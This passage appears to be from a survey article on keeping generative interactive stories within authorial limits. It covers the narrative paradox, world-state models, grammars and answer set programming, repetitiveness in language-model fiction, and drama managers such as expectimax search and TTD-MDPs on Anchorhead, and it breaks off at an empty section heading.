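# Bounding open-ended generative entertainment and simulation

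## Stories that respond to players, and what it means to bound them

An interactive narrative is a story whose course depends on what a player does. Examples include text adventures, computer games with branching plots, role-play with a chatbot, and simulated towns whose residents go about their routines while the player visits. Until recently, people had to write nearly every line such a story could contain. Many games and services now leave much of the writing to language models, programs trained to continue text, which can produce passages, characters and places that nobody wrote in advance. A generator's output space is everything it could produce in a given setting. A language model's output space includes almost anything words can express, and authors and operators want only some of it. Bounding a generator means keeping its output within limits they have chosen.

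In *Interactive Narrative*, a survey of about twenty years of research, Riedl and Bulitko (2013) imagine a player who takes the role of Hamlet. Shakespeare's Hamlet delays his revenge on his murderous uncle, King Claudius, for most of the play, but this player kills Claudius in the first act. The other characters still have lines that assume the king is alive, and the script doesn't cover what they should do next.

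A scripted game gives the player few chances to disrupt the author's story. The simplest kind is the choose-your-own-adventure book, a graph in which each node is a written passage and each arc is a choice the reader may make. Claudius can die early only if the author wrote that death and everything that follows from it. In a game where the player can swing a sword at will, the programmer might make Claudius invulnerable until the scene that needs him dead. Scripting keeps the author's story intact, but branching requires a lot of writing. As Riedl, Thue and Bulitko explain in *Game AI as Storytelling*, the material at least doubles at every branching point, and a player sees only one branch. Ten yes-or-no choices require 1,024 endings if the branches never rejoin.

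Other games use a drama manager, the part of a system that watches play and intervenes to shape the story. (Some papers say "experience manager", since a training exercise need not be dramatic.) Roberts and Isbell, in *A Survey and Qualitative Analysis of Recent Advances in Drama Management*, trace the idea to Brenda Laurel's work in the 1980s. Riedl and Bulitko describe two ways for a manager to respond to the attack on Claudius. It can intervene to make the attack fail, and their example is a gun that jams at the right moment. Or it can accommodate the death and find another route through the story, perhaps by giving Claudius's role to someone else. Polonius, for example, might take the crown and turn out to have shared the guilt. Both responses require the program to have a usable record of author intent, meaning what the human author wants to happen, or never to happen, in any playthrough.

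A language model given the opening of *Hamlet* and the player's sentence would probably write the killing and its aftermath, then let the player type again. The result may read better than anything in the scripted game. But nothing in the procedure checks whether the story can still become a tragedy, whether Claudius will still be dead forty turns later, or whether the description of the wound is suitable for a twelve-year-old player.

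### The narrative paradox and the boundary problem

Player agency is the player's power to take meaningful actions that change the story. Riedl and colleagues define it more broadly, as the ability to do whatever one wants at any time. They point out that games usually let players move around and handle objects freely but limit the plot to a single line or a few branches.

Aylett's *Emergent Narrative, Social Immersion and "Storification"* describes the difficulty of moving the Teletubbies, characters from a television programme for very small children, into a 3D world that a visitor could wander through. On television, the makers settle the script and every camera position, but in the 3D world a visitor could stand in the wrong place and miss the scene. Aylett called this a case of the "narrative paradox", an existing term for the conflict between a participant's need for freedom to act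 and a story's need for a satisfying structure. Aylett's later *Interactive Drama in Real and Virtual Worlds* presents a sharper conflict, in which the authored structure denies the very freedom that the participant requires.

Some player actions disrupt the author's story more than others. In *A Proposal for an Interactive Drama Architecture*, Magerko (2002) singles out actions that a player cannot take back, and compares them to a felony conviction that ends a run for president. A player who kills Claudius removes most of the scenes the author wrote, while one who insults him only makes the next scene awkward.

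The paradox becomes an engineering problem when someone has to write the program. *A Comparative Analysis of Story Representations for Interactive Narrative Systems* (Magerko, 2007) uses "story space" to mean the range of experiences that an author has in mind and encodes in the system. A boundary problem arises when a player's action conflicts with that authored content, and the program must detect the conflict and respond. Riedl and Bulitko observe that most players who cross the boundary do not know where it is, while others want to take the story in a different direction or test the program's limits.

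Researchers disagree about how strict the paradox is. Roberts and Isbell treat it almost as a law that preserving the designer's intent means taking autonomy away from the player. Adams (2013), in *Resolutions to Some Problems in Interactive Storytelling*, argues that the apparent conflict grows out of faulty and often unstated assumptions. There is also some experimental evidence against the strict version. In *Structure, Agency, and Improvisation in Human-Led Digital Interactive Narrative Exercises*, Fisher, Siler and Ware anonymously paired students from a game development class. One played an adventurer in a story about a stolen crown, and the other played game master, with roughly the powers of a drama manager. The two could communicate only through moves in the game. During the game, both rated whether every action in the story was important and well integrated, and whether they felt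 free to make choices that mattered.

Across 30 sessions with 25 students, Fisher and colleagues found a strong positive link between marks for structure and marks for freedom, whereas a trade-off in people's experience would have produced a negative one. The sample is small, and someone who enjoys a session may give it high marks all round, so the result is weak evidence on its own. It does fit what happens in any good tabletop game, where a human game master improvises around the players and the story still holds together. The paradox seems to come less from stories themselves than from programs, which have mostly been unable to turn an unexpected move into a better plot.

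### From strong story to strong autonomy

Systems also differ in who decides what the characters do, and Riedl and Bulitko place them along a range. At the strong-story end, characters do nothing without the drama manager's guidance and permission. At the strong-autonomy end, each character is an independent agent with no information about where the plot should go. Researchers use the term emergent narrative for a story that arises this way, from characters and rules interacting without a plot written in advance. Most systems fall between the two ends.

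Mateas and Stern (2003), in *Integrating Plot, Character and Natural Language Processing in the Interactive Drama Façade*, credit structured stories with unity, efficiency and pacing, since every part contributes and the player doesn't wait long for something to happen. Simulations offer freedom at every moment, and a space of possibilities often ten or more times larger than even a tangled plot graph allows. Façade, their one-act drama about a collapsing marriage, aims for the middle. In a simulation, a story may fail to emerge. Aylett compares emergent narrative to football, which produces late winning goals and disgraced stars but also many boring matches. Magerko doubts that emergence would ever produce *The Sixth Sense*, whose last-minute revelation depends on someone having planned every earlier scene around it.

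Riedl and Bulitko distinguish how autonomous the characters are from how much of the story a human author fixed beforehand. Language models make this distinction more useful than it was in 2013. When one model narrates everything, the characters have no independence, as in a strong-story system, but there may be no author's plan behind the narration. When several models each play one character, the system is close to strong autonomy. Neither set-up gives an author control over the plot unless someone builds that control in.

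### World states, player actions and system events

Most of the older methods share a simple formal picture. Clerc, Sallak and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative*, set it out in order to compare drama managers with one another. It starts from the world state, an explicit record of the facts that hold in the story world at a given moment. In their version of *Little Red Riding Hood*, one fact places the wolf in the forest and another records that the wolf is alive. Two kinds of thing can change the state: actions, which the player may propose, and events, which only the system can trigger. In symbols, a story system consists of

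- a set of states $S$, with a starting state $s_{\text{init}}$ and some goal states $S_{\text{goal}}$ where the story may end,
- a set of player actions $A$ and a separate set of system events $E$,
- a function $\gamma$, where $\gamma(s,t)$ is the state that results when the action or event $t$ happens in state $s$. It has no value if $t$ cannot happen there.

Each action or event has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can occur, and a list of facts that it adds and removes. For example, killing the wolf requires the wolf to be alive and removes the fact that it is alive. If $w$ is the current set of facts, the next set is $(w \setminus \text{Del}) \cup \text{Add}$, where $\text{Del}$ is the set of facts removed and $\text{Add}$ is the set of facts added.

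The drama manager is a policy, a rule that fixes a choice for every situation:

$$\mu(s, a) = t$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action that the player proposes (or a blank, if the player does nothing), and $t$ is what happens next. The player's action goes ahead when $t = a$; otherwise the manager has overruled the player, as when the gun jams. The boundary problem arises here when the story reaches what Clerc and colleagues call a problematic state, one that is not a goal and that no action or event leads out of. A *Hamlet* program would stop in such a state if Claudius died early and the program had nothing that could follow his death.

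A playthrough is a path through the story's states, and the quality of the story depends on the whole path. Riedl and Bulitko illustrate this with three regions of the state space. A good story passes through region A and later through region B, while any story that touches region C is poor. No single state shows whether the path so far has been good, which is why a drama manager usually considers possible future paths. Riedl and colleagues note that even a finite set of states allows infinitely many paths if the story can return to an earlier state.

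Authors usually work with units larger than single facts. They pick out plot points, which are events important enough for a drama manager to track, such as finding the key to a locked door. They may also write storylets, which are units of story content that each have a condition for when the system may use them. These conditions test the world state, so the system must keep one.

### Why a text-only system has no state to inspect

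A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Given the story so far, it produces a plausible continuation one small piece at a time. Most services choose each piece partly at random, so the same opening can lead to different stories.

The context window is the text that the model can use when it produces its next output. It has a fixed maximum length and holds the operator's instructions, recent turns of the story and any notes that the surrounding software inserts. When a story outgrows the window, the software has to drop or summarise earlier passages, and any fact lost in the process no longer affects the model's output.

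A persona is the character or manner that someone has told or trained the model to keep, such as a gruff innkeeper who has never left the village. Instructions like this change how likely different continuations are, but they seldom rule any out. Over a long run, the innkeeper may become chatty and well travelled. Drift is this gradual movement of a character, story or world away from its starting specification.

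None of this amounts to a world state. Clerc and colleagues point out that systems which produce the narrative directly as text, such as AI Dungeon, maintain nothing comparable, so applying the formal picture to them would require reconstructing a state from the generated prose. A program that stores explicit facts can check whether Claudius is alive by looking up one entry. In a text-only system, the answer is scattered over several pages, and a person or program has to infer it and can misread. The prose may also be ambiguous, since "Claudius fell and did not move" could describe either a death or a faint.

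Treating the whole transcript as the state would satisfy the definition but be of little use to an author, because almost every transcript occurs only once and nobody can write conditions for it in advance. The model's internal numbers may well encode something about Claudius being dead, but not as a list of facts that a drama manager can check and correct. So the policy $\mu$ has no reliable state to take as input, and $\gamma$, which would forbid a dead king from speaking, is missing.

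### Three different things to bound

People who want to limit a generator may have different limits in mind. An author usually wants a good, coherent story that builds, includes its important scenes, and reaches an ending. A second kind of limit keeps the world consistent, so that the dead stay dead and a locked door needs its key. Adams makes much the same distinction between problems of narrative flow and internal consistency. A third kind restricts content, and often someone other than the author sets it. An operator may forbid sexual material or instructions for making weapons, whatever the plot requires.

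Success with one does not guarantee success with the others. In the *Red Riding Hood* scenario, the player is the hunter, and the story is complete once the grandmother has her cake. In the author's key scene, the hunter kills the wolf while Red Riding Hood or her grandmother is still in its belly. A player who kills the wolf too early breaks no rule of the world, and the grandmother can still get her cake, but the key scene never happens. Conversely, a language model can write a gripping final act in which Claudius pours the poisoned wine even though he died in the first act.

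The question of what content is permissible applies to both. The usual tool is a content filter, a program that blocks, replaces or flags input or output that it classifies as breaking a rule. A filter may catch a lurid description of the stabbing but allow the scene with the dead man and the wine, because that scene contradicts the plot without breaking a content rule. A rule-based world can guarantee that Claudius stays dead, but it doesn't control how a language model describes the corpse. Designers of the older systems could mostly ignore this problem because a person had written the lines that players read.

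Filters also produce false positives, which means they flag acceptable material. These errors are likely in fiction because so much of it is about things nobody would want to happen. *Hamlet* contains a drowning that may be a suicide, several poisonings and a man stabbed through a curtain. A filter that reacted to violence and self-harm regardless of context would stop the play well before the last act, even if the player followed Shakespeare's script exactly.

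## Defining the space of possible stories before play

The surest way to keep a generator within limits is to build it so that it cannot produce anything outside them. Game developers did this long before language models with procedural content generation, in which a program assembles levels, planets or stories from parts and rules that people wrote. If the generator is small, an author can list and read every possible output before anyone plays.

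### Text grammars

A text grammar is a list of symbols, each with the texts that may replace it. In 2015 Compton, Kybartas and Mateas, in *Tracery*, described a tool of the same name for writers who may not think of themselves as programmers. A small grammar for it might look like this:

```
who:   ["baker", "child", "ghost", "knight", "thief"]
place: ["castle", "church", "crypt", "forest",
        "harbour", "lake", "market", "tower"]
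deed:  ["caught a fish", "found a letter", "hid a crown",
        "lost a shoe", "met a rival", "told a secret"]
story: ["One night the #who# went to the #place# and #deed#."]
```

The program starts from `story` and replaces each symbol between hash marks with one of that symbol's texts, chosen at random, until no symbols remain. One run might produce "One night the thief went to the lake and lost a shoe." The program can produce only 5 × 8 × 6 = 240 such sentences, and none of them can include a dragon because no list contains one.

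Replacement texts can contain symbols, so a story can hold another story inside it. If a grammar refers back to itself, there is no limit on how long its stories can get, and its author can't read them all, although every word still comes from the lists. Tracery can also save a choice, such as a hero's name, and reuse it later, but it keeps no model of the world. It picks the place without regard to what happens there, so the 240 stories include one where a knight catches a fish in a tower. An author can write separate lists for each awkward case, but the number of lists grows quickly when the cases overlap.

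Compton and colleagues also tried using a plot from MEXICA, an older story generator. They turned each element of the plot into a symbol with several possible wordings, so the language changed from run to run while the plot stayed the same.

### Constraints and solvers

Answer set programming copes better with overlapping cases. The author writes down what may be true and what must never be true, and a general-purpose program called a solver finds the combinations that fit. Here are the same 240 stories with two prohibitions added:

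```
{ who(baker); who(child); who(ghost); who(knight); who(thief) } = 1.
{ place(castle); place(church); place(crypt); place(forest);
  place(harbour); place(lake); place(market); place(tower) } = 1.
{ deed(fish); deed(letter); deed(crown);
  deed(shoe); deed(rival); deed(secret) } = 1.
```

closed_to_ghosts(church).   closed_to_ghosts(market).
water(harbour).             water(lake).

:- who(ghost), place(P), closed_to_ghosts(P).
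:- deed(fish), place(P), not water(P).
```

The solver must pick exactly one item from each group in braces. A line that begins with `:-` forbids a combination, so the ghost cannot enter the church or the market, and nobody can catch a fish away from water.

The ghost rule excludes 1 × 2 × 6 = 12 stories and the fish rule excludes 5 × 6 × 1 = 30. Two stories break both rules, since the ghost might fish in the church or in the market, and they should count only once:

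$$240 - (12 + 30 - 2) = 200$$

The solver returns only combinations that satisfy every line, so the ghost can no longer visit the church. Smith and Mateas explain in *Answer Set Programming for Procedural Content Generation* (2011) that constraints limit the search itself as well as its final results. A typical solver settles one fact at a time and backtracks as soon as the facts so far break a rule. Once it has chosen the ghost and the church, it rules out all six stories that share them without checking their deeds.

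An author can also use a solver to check that something cannot happen. *Generating Explorable Narrative Spaces with Answer Set Programming* (Dabral and Martens, 2020) gives the example of a hero who sets out to kill a dragon, choosing companions, objects and routes that each belong to an element such as fire or ice. After seeing a few generated stories, a user guesses that the hero always wins with three elements and no repeats. The user then requests a story that meets those conditions but in which the dragon survives. The solver returns "UNSATISFIABLE", which means that no such story exists under the rules, something a few sample stories could not establish.

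The guarantee covers only the rules the author expressed in symbols, so stories that break a forgotten rule can still appear. Dabral and Martens report that stories longer than 20 steps could need more than 8 GB of memory, and that many stories in a full listing differ only in trivial details. Siler and Ware (2025), in *An Answer Set Encoding for Narrative Planning with Theory of Mind*, found that specialised story planners still run faster than their answer set version. They also argue that having to define the story space exactly, often seen as a drawback of such systems, is a reason to study them.

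### Expressive range

All 200 remaining stories are valid, but with a larger generator an author also wants to know which kinds of result dominate. In 2010 Smith and Whitehead, in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator*, proposed a way to find out, now known as expressive range analysis. They tried it on Launchpad, their own generator of levels for platform games. They chose two measures: linearity, or how closely a level's platforms follow a straight line, and leniency, or how forgiving the level is. Then they generated 10,000 levels, scored each one, and plotted the scores with one measure on each axis. Gaps in such a plot show kinds of level that the generator seldom or never makes, and peaks show kinds that it makes very often. Finally they changed Launchpad's settings and compared the plots. (Some drama managers, by contrast, steer play towards a distribution of stories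 that the author has chosen.)

Launchpad's levels clustered at the linear end. Smith and Whitehead attribute this to a late change to the code, which slightly raised the chance of repeating a component once it had appeared. They say they would never have noticed the effect without the plot. But the method depends heavily on choosing the right measures. For example, plotting the 240 stories by sentence length would show nothing about ghosts in churches.

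Even a huge space can feel uniform. Kate Compton, who worked on the game *Spore* and on Tracery, called this the problem of procedural oatmeal. *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* (2016) relays her point that it is easy to pour 10,000 bowls of plain oatmeal, each with its oats in different positions, but very hard to make those differences matter.

*Why Oatmeal is Cheap* (Rabii and Cook, 2023) proves a link between the number of things a generator can produce and the complexity of the most complex one. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. The link exists partly because a generator plus a number that picks out one of its $N$ results is itself a program for that result. No result can therefore be much more complex than the generator's length plus $\log_2 N$ bits. Going from 10,000 results to 20,000 raises this limit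 by one bit.

Compton's own fix for *Spore* was cruder. According to Game Developer, Compton looked through as many generated planets as possible and listed the seed numbers of the good ones, so that the generator could reproduce them. The list is a real bound because a person has seen every planet on it. An operator could do the same with a language model by saving approved passages, but then the text would no longer be generated in response to the player.

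### How alike language models' stories are

Language models have a far larger output space than Launchpad, but their stories are still repetitive. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models with five prompts and found that 11 words occur in 88.3% of them. They include the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. These words are uncommon in published literature and in the text models first learn from, but they do occur in preference data, the examples of better and worse answers that developers use in later training. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models have probably learned from the same preference data.

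*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests that were not limited to fiction. Each model answered each request 50 times, each time in a separate conversation. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

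How much this proves is in dispute. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same scores, but also finds that answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express quite different ideas. Much of the similarity therefore comes from sharing a topic and a format. Some of the effect remains, since the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues add that nobody had measured how much people's answers to the same requests would vary.

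*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from 10 models with stories people had posted on a Reddit writing forum. Human judges and automatic methods both rated the models' stories as more alike than the human ones. *Echoes in AI* (2025) similarly found that plot elements from one model's stories recurred in its other samples and in other models' stories, while the models rarely reproduced human plots. The sameness therefore seems real for fiction, though its extent across open-ended requests in general is uncertain.

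This repetition is also hard to reduce. Telling a model what to avoid, or raising the randomness, had little effect in Thennal D K and Hatzel's tests. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests for metaphors, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Taking the choice away from the model works better where an author can do it. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which covers 20 models and 44,782 stories, drawing names from outside the model removed 89% of the excess repetition.

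This repetition does not limit what the models can produce, because rare answers still occur. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The rest included 23 comparisons that each appeared fewer than seven times. An author who read ten answers would see mostly rivers and might see none of the rare comparisons.

### Outlines from a solver, prose from a model

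*Guiding and Diversifying LLM-Based Story Generation via Answer Set Programming* (Wang and Kreminski, 2024) uses a solver to plan the plot and a language model to write the prose. Each story has seven scenes, and each scene has one of nine functions, such as introducing a character or adding a twist. Fifteen short constraints exclude bad sequences. For example, one stops two consecutive scenes from having the same function, and another prevents conflict between characters until the story has introduced at least two. The solver found 401,990 valid outlines. The program picks one at random, turns each scene into a writing instruction, and has GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, write a paragraph for each.

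For each of six premises, Wang and Kreminski generated ten stories this way and ten from the premise alone. The guided stories were consistently more varied on a similarity measure much like the one in *Artificial Hivemind*, but readers did not systematically judge them. Because the variety comes from random choice, a smaller share of each story reflects what the user wanted, as Wang and Kreminski admit.

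The solver guarantees only the outline. A model instructed to introduce a rival in the third paragraph might also kill the rival there, and no part of the program would detect it. The pairing of MEXICA with Tracery didn't have this weakness, because every possible wording came from a list.

### Elsewise

Interactive stories are harder to foresee because the player's words also affect the output. *ELSEWISE* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents an authoring tool that shows writers what might happen. The writer describes a world and its characters in ordinary language and adds rules that each pair a condition with an effect, much as a storylet does. A language model runs the game from this description. Simulated players, also driven by a model and imitating several known types of player, then play it so that the writer can see the results.

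To compare the playthroughs, the author names something to track, such as how brave the main character is, and lists its possible values. A language model labels each round with one of those values. Elsewise then groups rounds that share a label and come at the same point in different playthroughs, and draws a line from one group to the next if any playthrough moved between them. The resulting chart looks like a plan of a branching story, but its branches come from play rather than from the author.

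Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary author whose story about a duckling and a bullying goose is meant to teach children the value of courage. The charts show that the duckling can end up happy without courage by moving to another pond, so the author adds a rule that prevents the duckling from leaving.

Their study had 12 participants, half of them independent developers who had released interactive stories. Each wrote one story with Elsewise and another with a version that had a playtesting panel in place of the charts, in an order that varied between people. All the playthroughs in Elsewise came from simulated players and lasted five rounds. Afterwards participants rated each tool on seven-point scales:

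| What participants rated | Elsewise (median) | Playtesting (median) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating what players would experience | 6 | 3.5 | 0.031 |
| Control over the story | 6 | 4 | 0.052 |
| Ease of exploring ideas | 5.5 | 4 | 0.021 |
| Feeling expressive and creative | 6 | 5 | 0.046 |

Several participants learned that they didn't play as a real player might. "When I'm playtesting I'm intentionally triggering the key plot points," one said, and real players may not do that. Another began with a rule about a cat helping a mouse, then realised it should apply to any two characters who help each other. Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of writing is subtractive, because an author starts with an almost boundless space of possible stories and removes those that don't belong, which is hard to do without first seeing what the space contains.

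These ratings measure participants' confidence, and nobody checked their expectations against human players. Participants also saw about 54 rounds of play with Elsewise and only 17 without it, so some of the benefit may come from the extra examples rather than the charts. One participant dismissed most surprises as outliers that did not reduce their confidence. Dismissing outliers is reasonable when judging plot, but not when checking for material that an operator must never show to a child.

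### Why sampling cannot prove that an output is impossible

If a forbidden event has probability $p$ in each playthrough, the chance that it appears in none of $n$ independent playthroughs is $(1-p)^n$. The average Elsewise participant explored about eleven playthroughs, so an event that happens one time in ten would have almost a one-in-three chance of never appearing. Participants also changed their rules along the way, so the final version of each story was tested in even fewer playthroughs.

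More samples help, but slowly. If $n$ playthroughs show no forbidden event, the probability $p$ of one in any playthrough could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean playthroughs, that limit is 3 in 10,000, or about 300 events a day on a service with a million daily playthroughs. The limit holds only if real players behave like the sampled ones, but some will try to cause the forbidden event. If the author edits a rule or the operator changes the model, the old count no longer applies.

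*DendryScope*, by Otto, Chen and Smith, uses answer set programming to summarise every possible playthrough of a story whose passages were all written by people, and designers can query the whole set. This works because the passages and their conditions give the solver a complete description to search. A language model has no comparable description, only billions of learned numbers and whatever the player has typed. Some sampling settings discard the least likely next words, so a particular sentence may be impossible after a particular opening. To rely on that, an author would have to show that it holds for every opening a player could create.

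## Drama managers that score possible futures

An author who can't rule out every bad story in advance can have a drama manager steer away from them during play. In 1992 Joseph Bates proposed treating this as a search problem, like chess, and Peter Weyhrauch built and tested such a manager for a 1997 doctoral thesis. The program looks ahead at the stories that could still happen, scores them, and chooses the intervention with the best expected score. Story planners, by contrast, start from a fixed plot and repair it when the player breaks it. Researchers now call Weyhrauch's approach declarative optimization-based drama management, in which the author declares what makes a playthrough good and the program works out how to bring it about.

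### Plot points, actions and a player model

Most of the experiments use *Anchorhead*, a text adventure by Michael S. Gentry in the style of H. P. Lovecraft. *Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead* (Nelson and Mateas, 2005) adapts the game's second day, which has two subplots. In one, the heroine finds a puzzle box in a safe, gets a shopkeeper to open it, fits the lens from the box to a telescope, and sees an evil god approaching Earth on a comet. In the other, she gives a vagrant a flask of liquor and learns from him about William, a child whose coffin turns out to contain an animal's skeleton.

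The author first lists the plot points and the ordering constraints between them. For example, the player must find the safe and get its combination before opening it, and must have heard of William, which can happen in three ways, before asking the vagrant about him. The constraints exclude only orders of events that are physically impossible in the game world, so dull but possible orders remain.

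The manager records that the player has found the safe, but not which rooms she searched on the way. The author therefore has to decide how much detail to include. Nelson and Mateas suggest making a plot point of anything the manager might need to change and anything that noticeably affects the story's quality. Extra detail slows the search and can distort the scores, because a conversation split into ten plot points counts ten times as much as one treated as a single plot point.

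The author also lists what the manager may do:

- **Cause** a plot point, for example by having the vagrant volunteer his life story.
- **Deny** a plot point, so that it cannot happen. If the player hasn't found the safe yet, the bookcase that hides it can become an ordinary bookcase.
- **Undeny** a plot point after a temporary denial, perhaps by putting the safe in a room she hasn't visited.
- **Hint** at a plot point, which makes it more likely. The vagrant might mention that the key to the crypt is in the basement.

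To look ahead, the manager also needs a player model, which gives the probability of each possible next plot point. In Weyhrauch's model, which most later work kept, the player is equally likely to reach any plot point that the constraints allow, except that a hint multiplies the chance of its target by a number the author sets.

### The evaluation function

The author's evaluation function gives each completed playthrough a score. It is a weighted sum of features, each running from 0 to 1, and the weights express how much the author cares about each one. Nelson and Mateas used seven for *Anchorhead*:

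| Feature | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Location flow | Successive plot points in the same place |
| Thought flow | Successive plot points on the same topic, such as the safe and then its combination |
| Motivation | Plot points that earlier events gave the player a reason to pursue |
| Plot mixing | An opening that draws on several subplots |
| Plot homing | A later part that stays with one subplot |
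| Choices | Many plot points that could have come next at each step |
| Manipulativity | Few interventions that a player would find suspicious |

Some of these features would make little sense for a novel. A novel can move between places freely, but Weyhrauch argued that a player who keeps changing location is probably stuck and wandering. The function rates the experience of playing, so it also includes the choices feature. Nelson and Mateas warned that without it, a manager with plenty of denials would block everything except the story that scored best on the other features.

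### Looking ahead with expectimax

A chess program assumes that its opponent will pick the move that hurts it most. A player isn't trying to ruin the author's score, so the drama manager takes an average over what the player might do. This kind of search is called expectimax. If $h$ is the history so far, its value is

$$V(h)=\max_a \sum_p P(p\mid h,a)\,V(h,a,p)$$

where $a$ is an action the manager could take (including none), $p$ is a plot point that could follow, and $P$ comes from the player model. The value of a completed story is its score from the evaluation function. The search works backwards from those scores to the present moment.

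Suppose the player has just found the safe, and three plot points could come next. Stories score 0.8 on average if she gets the combination next, and 0.5 if she buys an amulet or questions the vagrant. If the manager does nothing, each is equally likely and the expected score is $(0.8+0.5+0.5)/3=0.6$. A hint that makes the combination three times as likely as each alternative raises it to $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.5=0.68$. Causing her to get the combination raises it to 0.8.

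Intervening also lowers the scores for choices and manipulativity. If this takes 0.02 off the hint's total and 0.15 off the causer's, the totals are 0.66 and 0.65, so the manager gives the hint. If the author had set the weights so that the causer lost only 0.10, its total would be 0.70 and the manager would give her the combination.

### From *Tea for Three* to *Anchorhead*

Searching every possible future quickly becomes impractical. Weyhrauch's test story, *Tea for Three*, was a simplified version of the detective game *Deadline*, and a full search of it needed a table of about 2.7 million entries. Nelson and Mateas estimated that the one day of *Anchorhead* they used would need at least hundreds of millions of entries. Weyhrauch had also tried a less demanding method, which searches a few moves ahead, completes the story at random many times from each point it reaches, and averages the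 scores.

In *Tea for Three*, looking just one move ahead, which takes less computation than full search, raised the average score above those of 97% of playthroughs without a manager. Full search raised it above 99%. All these playthroughs used simulated players who behaved as the player model assumes.

On *Anchorhead* the same method reached only the 64th percentile. Nelson and Mateas wondered whether they had given the manager too few useful actions, so they tried a "synthetic" set that could cause any plot point, or temporarily deny it and later allow it again, although nobody could plausibly build many of these actions into the game. Scores fell below those of unmanaged play. A thorough search could not do worse than unmanaged play, because it could always choose to do nothing. But the method's random completions include no further actions by the manager, so it misjudges any action that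 helps only in combination with a later one, such as hiding an object now and returning it when it matters.

Nelson, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Declarative Optimization-Based Drama Management*, moved most of the computation to before the game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. Over many thousands of simulated games, their program learned to estimate the final score that each unfinished story would lead to. They got the best results by training it with simulated players who sometimes cooperated with the drama manager and sometimes worked against it.

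On a single subplot of *Anchorhead*, the learned manager's average reached the 83rd percentile, compared with about the 42nd for sampling search. On the larger version with both subplots, no method did particularly well with the realistic actions. With the synthetic set, the learned manager scored very highly almost every time, but Nelson and colleagues found that the stories it produced were nearly all identical.

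### Aiming for a spread of stories

In 2006, Roberts, Nelson and colleagues argued in *Targeting Specific Distributions of Trajectories in MDPs* that a manager with powerful actions that maximizes a score will steer everyone into the same top-scoring story, which leaves little reason to play twice. They instead had the game's author specify how often each story should occur, and the manager tries to match those frequencies. Their framework is called a targeted trajectory distribution Markov decision process (TTD-MDP). A Markov decision process is a standard model of choosing actions whose outcomes are partly random, and a trajectory here is a whole sequence of plot points.

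There are too many possible stories to assign each a probability by hand, so the target distribution has to come from a shorter specification. Roberts and colleagues derived it from the evaluation function. They gave stories that scored below 0.55 a probability of zero and made all the others possible, with better ones somewhat more likely. In *Authorial Idioms for Target Distributions in TTD-MDPs*, Roberts, Bhat and colleagues (2007) instead built the distribution around a few prototype stories.

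Bhat, Roberts and colleagues (2007), in *A Globally Optimal Algorithm for TTD-MDPs*, measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, usually shortened to KL divergence. If $p(\tau)$ is the target probability of story $\tau$ and $q(\tau)$ is its actual probability under the manager, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and positive otherwise. Minimizing it over all stories at once sounds as hard as full search, but the problem splits into small pieces. A story's probability is a product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum with a separate term for each step. At an unfinished story $t$, the manager needs only to choose the probabilities $\pi(a)$ of its actions that maximize

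$$\sum_{t'} m(t')\,\log\sum_a P(t'\mid a,t)\,\pi(a)$$

Here $t'$ stands for each way the story could continue by one plot point, and $m(t')$ is the total target probability of all complete stories that begin with $t'$. The probabilities $\pi(a)$ must add to one, but no constraint links them to the choices at any other point in the story. Solving each point separately therefore gives the best overall result, and the manager can solve only the points that the player reaches. In tests on a simple grid, solving each point took about a millisecond. Calculating $m(t')$ takes the most computation, and in a large story the program may have to estimate it by sampling.

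For example, say the author wants 70% of players to visit the vagrant next and 30% to visit the shop. A hint about the vagrant sends 90% to him and 10% to the shop, while doing nothing splits players evenly. If the manager hints with probability $x$, the share who visit the vagrant is

$$0.9x+0.5(1-x)=0.5+0.4x$$

This equals 0.7 when $x=0.5$, so the manager should hint half the time. If the target is 95/5, the manager can do no better than always hint, which sends only 90% to the vagrant. Roberts and colleagues state the general condition for reaching a target: for every possible next plot point, at least one action must make it at least as likely as the target requires, and at least one must make it no more likely than that.

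The condition matters most when the author wants something never to happen. With only these two actions, one player in ten still goes to the shop even when the author's target is zero. KL divergence also gives such failures no extra penalty. A forbidden story has $p(\tau)=0$, so its term in the sum is zero, and it raises the divergence only by taking probability away from stories the author wants. An author who needs a guarantee has to supply an action that denies the plot point outright.

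On *Anchorhead*, the method of Roberts and colleagues nearly eliminated stories that scored below 0.55 and produced a range of stories above that. This result depended on switching to sampling search when players strayed outside the sample of stories the program had prepared for, which happened often. When the manager stopped intervening at that point instead, low-scoring stories became more common than with no manager at all.

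### Random coercion and the weight on choices

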